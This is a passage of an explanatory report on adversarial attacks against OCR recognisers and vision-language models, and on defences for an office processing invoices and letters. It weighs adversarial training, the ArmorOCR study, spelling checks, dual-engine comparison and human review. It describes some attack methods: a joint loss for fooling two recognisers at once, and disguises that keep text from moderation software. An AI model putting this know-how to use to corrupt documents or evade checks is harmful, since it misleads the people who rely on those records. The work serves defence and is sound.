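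The length of the output is a bigger difficulty, because a recogniser has to get every character in a line right, while a classifier has to get only one answer right. If the recogniser's confidence in each character were independent of the others, it would need to average about 98.6% per character under attack to keep its confidence in a 49-character line above 50%.

Song and Shmatikov's other objection is harder to answer. Two nearly identical images of text can contain different words, whereas researchers who study photographs often assume that nearly identical images show the same thing. On a coarse scan, the decimal point in "14.00" might be a square of four black pixels. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, removing the point is an L2 change of 2. Adversarial training that allows L2 changes of up to 2 would therefore include a picture of "1400" labelled "14.00". The same picture would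 be labelled "1400" elsewhere in the training data, and the recogniser can't match both labels.

How much this conflict matters depends on the attack budget. With an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels, the attack can't remove a black decimal point or draw a new stroke, so the conflict hardly arises in crisp print. But that budget excludes attacks that flip whole pixels on a binarised page. To cover those, a defender has to measure the budget in flipped pixels, and four flips are enough to delete the decimal point again.

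Tesseract rejects noisy images, which limits what an attacker can do. Adversarial training would teach it to accept such images, so if the training worked only partly, Tesseract might output a wrong word for some altered images that it now rejects.

### Few tests on recognisers

Adversarial training worked best of the defences that Fronteau and colleagues tried on document-image classifiers. For recognisers of printed or handwritten lines, it is hard to find a published test that reports accuracy both with and without an attack after such training, though there are related experiments.

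*BusiNet* (2022) describes a network that finds text in business documents but doesn't transcribe it. The network is trained partly on adversarial examples made by PGD with an L2 budget, to help it cope with unfamiliar scanner noise rather than attacks. The reasoning is that a model that withstands every attack within a budget also withstands any accidental change of that size. This is true, but accidental changes are often large in L2 terms. Random noise of about 5 grey levels per pixel, spread over an image of a million pixels, has an L2 size of about 20, ten times the budget of 2 in the example above.

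*Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) tests adversarially trained networks as CAPTCHA solvers. Half the images in each training batch of 32 were adversarial, with random perturbation budgets of up to 16 grey levels, and each had 0.3 times the weight of a clean image in the loss. ResNet50 reached 96.2% accuracy in training but read only 4.0% of the new CAPTCHAs, and VGG19 fell from 89.8% to 2.2%.

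These CAPTCHAs also contained artificial foreground shapes and shifted colour channels, which the training had not covered. The paper gives this as the reason adversarial training didn't help. The experiment suggests that the protection may not extend to other kinds of change, but it provides little evidence of how well such training works against the perturbations it was designed for. Comparing training accuracy with test accuracy also exaggerates the drop, because networks usually do better on their training images.

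In a third experiment, Imam (2021) used the term "adversarial training" more loosely. *Adversary-Aware, Machine Learning-based Detection of Spam in Twitter Hashtags* describes an OCR system trained partly on images that spammers had posted, some with deliberately misspelt words. No one had computed a perturbation for these images. The system recognised 57.1% of 49 English samples from Twitter, compared with 51.0% for Google's OCR service, a difference of three samples. On 102 Arabic samples, it recognised 46.0% against 33.3%. Because the comparison is with other companies' products, it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the spam images.

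Kumar and colleagues criticise adversarial training in general because it takes a lot of computation, often has to be repeated for each model, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and may fail against new attacks. The extra computation is certain, but without a proper test on a line recogniser, nobody can say how large the other drawbacks would be or whether the gain would justify them.

### Text in disguise

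There is more evidence on training models to read visibly disguised text. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called AdvSpot and a vision-language model trained to read such text. AdvSpot has 383 images and 389 questions about the text in them. The disguises fall into 13 types, such as mirrored writing, letters made of dots and words blended into an AI-generated landscape.

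Unlike faint perturbations computed from gradients, all of these disguises are obvious to a person, who can still read the words. The aim is usually different too, since someone who hides an advertisement in a picture of bamboo wants people to read it and moderation software to miss it. Some types, such as handwriting and motion blur, needn't be deliberate, so they fall outside the definition of an adversarial example used here.

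Cao and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, and trained it in two stages on synthetic images. In the first stage, a "student" copy of the model received the disguised image and wrote an answer. A "teacher" copy, whose parameters stayed fixed, received an easier view of the same image (resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed), a description of the disguise or of the transformation, and the correct text. For each token of the student's answer, the training lowered the divergence between the two copies' probabilities:

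$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_k p_t(k) \ln \frac{p_t(k)}{p_s(k)}$$

If the teacher gives the letter "V" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, and both assign the rest to the same other letter, the divergence is 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/7), or about 0.79. It is zero when the two copies agree. The student learns to get from the original view what the teacher got from the easier one. A separate loss applied to the tokens in which the model describes the image before answering, and it gave more weight to places where the teacher was more confident than the student.

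The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The tasks were locating a given text, reading the text in a given box, finding and reading all the text, and answering a question.

Accuracy on AdvSpot rose from 29.8% to 46.8% after the first stage and 57.1% after the second. Cao and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the total gain at 22.1 to 32.8 points. The best of the other models they tested, Gemini-3.6-Flash, scored 47.6%. The gains varied greatly by type of disguise:

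| Type of disguise | Qwen3-VL-8B, % | ArmorOCR, % |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7 | 82.9 |
| Letters built from symbols | 0.0 | 68.6 |
| Letters made of lines | 2.9 | 54.3 |
| Letters made of dots | 23.3 | 63.3 |
| Pattern laid over the text | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| Mirrored text | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Handwriting | 36.7 | 46.7 |
| Blur, noise or compression added later | 53.3 | 60.0 |
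| Rotated text | 48.6 | 54.3 |
| Blur or glare from the camera | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Tiny text | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Low contrast | 45.7 | 42.9 |
| Stylised letters | 30.0 | 26.7 |

Each type has only 30 or 35 samples, so the differences in the last four rows amount to one sample each. The training made no measurable difference in those rows, which include the tiny and low-contrast text that a council is much more likely to receive than words hidden in a landscape.

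The training images came from a program that produced several of these disguises, so the model might have learned patterns specific to that program. To check this, Cao and colleagues made 400 new images of four disguise types, using different generators and patterns. ArmorOCR read 59.3% of them and the original model 7.5%, so the training also helped with new variants of familiar disguises. On SmuggleBench, a benchmark from another team, the average score rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%. Performance on three ordinary OCR benchmarks stayed about the same.

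Cao and colleagues report no test with computed perturbations, so it is unclear whether ArmorOCR resists them better than the original model does. An attacker with ArmorOCR's parameters could compute gradients through it in the usual way.

### Spelling as an alarm

An office that can't retrain its recogniser can look for signs of an attack. Some detectors rebuild the image with an autoencoder trained on clean images and flag it if the result differs too much from the original. However, Kumar and colleagues cite work in which small changes got past autoencoder defences. Other detectors check only the output text, which takes less computation and works with any OCR program.

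Imam, Vasilakis and Kolovos (2022), in *OCR post-correction for detecting adversarial text images*, developed a checker of the second sort for spam and abusive messages. They replaced letters with lookalikes ("a" with "@", "s" with "$", "l" with "1") and rendered the altered text as images. For each word in the OCR output, their program first looks for a match in a dictionary. If there is none, it looks for symbols, repeated letters and swapped letters and tries to undo them. For the remaining errors it uses a standard spelling rule, which chooses the correction *c* of a written word *w* that maximises

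$$P(c)\, P(w \mid c)$$

The first factor is how common the correction *c* is, and the second is how likely someone who meant *c* is to have written *w*. The program also records the type of error, because a "$" in place of an "s" suggests intent more strongly than a typing mistake does. The program sends the words it can't correct to a security analyst.

Imam and colleagues report that the correction improved the robustness of three OCR models by at least 10% and outperformed five spellcheckers. Imam's thesis describes a survey of 220 people, who recognised the altered words with at least 91% accuracy. They chose from a list of answers, which is easier than reading a word unaided.

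The attack in this study alters the spelling of the text. If an image shows "Bu$y" and the OCR program outputs "Bu$y", the transcription is correct, and the checker has to recover what the sender meant. The results therefore don't show how well the checker would detect a perturbation that makes an OCR program misread a correctly spelt word. The same corrections could also introduce errors into business documents, since a product code may well contain a 0 or a 1 next to letters.

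The checker would do nothing about the supplier's letter, because it accepts any word in the dictionary, including "now".

### Sense, dates and amounts

A stricter check would test whether the whole text makes sense. In 2018 Song and Shmatikov knew of no automatic system that could do this. They expected that a system sensitive enough to catch a single odd word would raise many false alarms and would itself be open to attack. Language models can now estimate how plausible a sentence is, so automatic checking is no longer out of reach, but false alarms remain a problem. If the council scans 10,000 pages a day and a checker wrongly flags 1% of them, the clerks must review 100 harmless pages a day, perhaps to find one altered page a year.

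The check also depends on the attacker choosing a change that contradicts the rest of the text. A good language model might detect the contradiction in Song and Shmatikov's altered email about US troops. It would have no contradiction to detect in a letter altered to read "We have now received your payment of 1,400 euros", unless the letter went on to threaten legal action.

Changed dates and amounts are even harder to notice, and Song and Shmatikov accept that language processing can hardly detect them. In the altered dinner invitation, the new weekday matched the new date, so even a program that checked the date against a calendar would have found no error. To find such changes, the office needs a second source for the date or amount.

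### A second OCR program

The obvious second source is another OCR program. If one outputs "now" and the other "not", at least one of them is wrong.

Gupta, Del Corro and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Multi-View Post-OCR Error Correction With Language Models*, study how a language model can correct ordinary OCR errors by combining several outputs from the same document into a text with fewer errors than any single output. Under attack, this automatic method could pick the wrong output, because a language model may well assign a higher probability to the altered sentence "We have now received your payment" than to the original. A person should therefore review disagreements over important words.

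The case for using two programs to detect attacks is inferred from the fact that images altered to fool one often fail to fool another. Xu and colleagues' altered images fooled a second recogniser in at most a third of cases, so comparing the two recognisers' outputs would have exposed most of the attacks. Two programs with different preprocessing should do even better.

But those attackers were not trying to fool both. Someone with the parameters of both recognisers, *f*₁ and *f*₂, could add their losses together:

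$$\min_{x'} \; c_1 L_1\big(f_1(x'),\, t'\big) + c_2 L_2\big(f_2(x'),\, t'\big) + \|x - x'\|_2^2$$

The alteration then has to work on two models at once, so it would probably be larger. A fair test of engine agreement would use this attack and report how often both programs output the attacker's target. The office can make the attack harder by keeping the second program secret or choosing one whose parameters aren't public.

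False alarms limit how much text the office can check by comparing outputs. If each program independently misreads 1% of characters, at least one of them will make a mistake in about 63% of 49-character lines, and in about 10% of five-character amounts such as "1,400". Comparing only amounts, names and account numbers is therefore much more practical, though it would miss the "not" in the supplier's letter.

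### Confidence scores

Many OCR programs report a confidence score for each word, and an office can send low-scoring words to a clerk. This should catch attacks that stop as soon as the output changes, because the wrong reading is then barely more likely than the right one. In the two-position example, the attacker's string becomes more likely than the correct one when each has a probability of about a third.

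Attackers can get past a confidence threshold, since Song and Shmatikov's printed example and some of Balkanski and colleagues' altered cheques produced wrong readings with high confidence scores. A threshold helps somewhat because the attacker has to make a larger alteration, but a high score is not evidence that a page is genuine.

### Sums and records

The best evidence on cross-checks comes from the same cheque software, which compares the amount in figures with the amount in words. Balkanski and colleagues designed their attack to beat this comparison, and it succeeded on only 17.1% of the cheques.

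Software can check an invoice's total by adding up the items. If the supplier charges 900 euros for repairs and 500 for parts, an attacker who turns the total of 1,400 into 7,400 also has to turn 900 into 6,900 or 500 into 6,500. This is only a modest obstacle where a single change is easy. Two independent changes would both succeed 86% of the time at the 93% success rate that Song and Shmatikov reached on single words, but less than 7% of the time at the 25.7% that Beerens and Higham reached on TrOCR. Pintore and colleagues' results on invoices also suggest that a second change makes the attack harder, since their attack on Donut almost never produced two chosen answers at once. This is an inference, because they did not test arithmetic checks.

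The supplier can avoid the check by sending an invoice with a single line and no subtotal. Check digits also fail to stop deliberate fraud. The two in an international bank account number expose any single misread digit, but a fraudster will use a real account to receive the money, and its check digits will be correct.

Comparing the invoice with the council's own records should be much stronger. The purchase order lists 1,400 euros and the supplier's file has the account number, and altering the page can't change either record. This too is inferred from how the attacks work, not from a test, but the comparison doesn't depend on which OCR program the council uses or how well the perturbation is designed. It fails where no independent record exists, as with most letters.

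### Comparing the text with the page

Anyone who carefully compares the transcript with the image will find the error, whatever method the attacker used to cause it. The practical questions are which pages to compare and how to compare them.

Song and Shmatikov consider a procedure in which a person first reads the OCR output and looks at the image only if the output seems meaningless. They object to relying on people at all. The procedure would also miss the most dangerous cases, because output such as "now received" is meaningful, so the reviewer has to see the image every time.

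Random sampling is a poor way to catch a rare attack. If the council checks 2% of its pages, a single altered page has a 98% chance of being missed. An attacker would have to send 35 altered pages before the council had a better than even chance of finding at least one. Sampling does give the council a good estimate of its ordinary error rate, which helps it set thresholds for the other checks.

Reviewers can do more if they concentrate on the fields that matter. The council could have a clerk check the amount and account number on every invoice above 1,000 euros. It would probably be safer for the clerk to type the amount from the image without seeing the software's version, because people tend to accept a figure that is already filled in. The software can then compare the two. The experiments described here did not include such a procedure, so it is unknown how many altered amounts tired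 or hurried clerks would catch.

If an alteration causes OCR errors that keep a supplier's letter out of the search results, reviewers who check only those results will never see it. To find such errors, they also have to sample pages that the search did not return.
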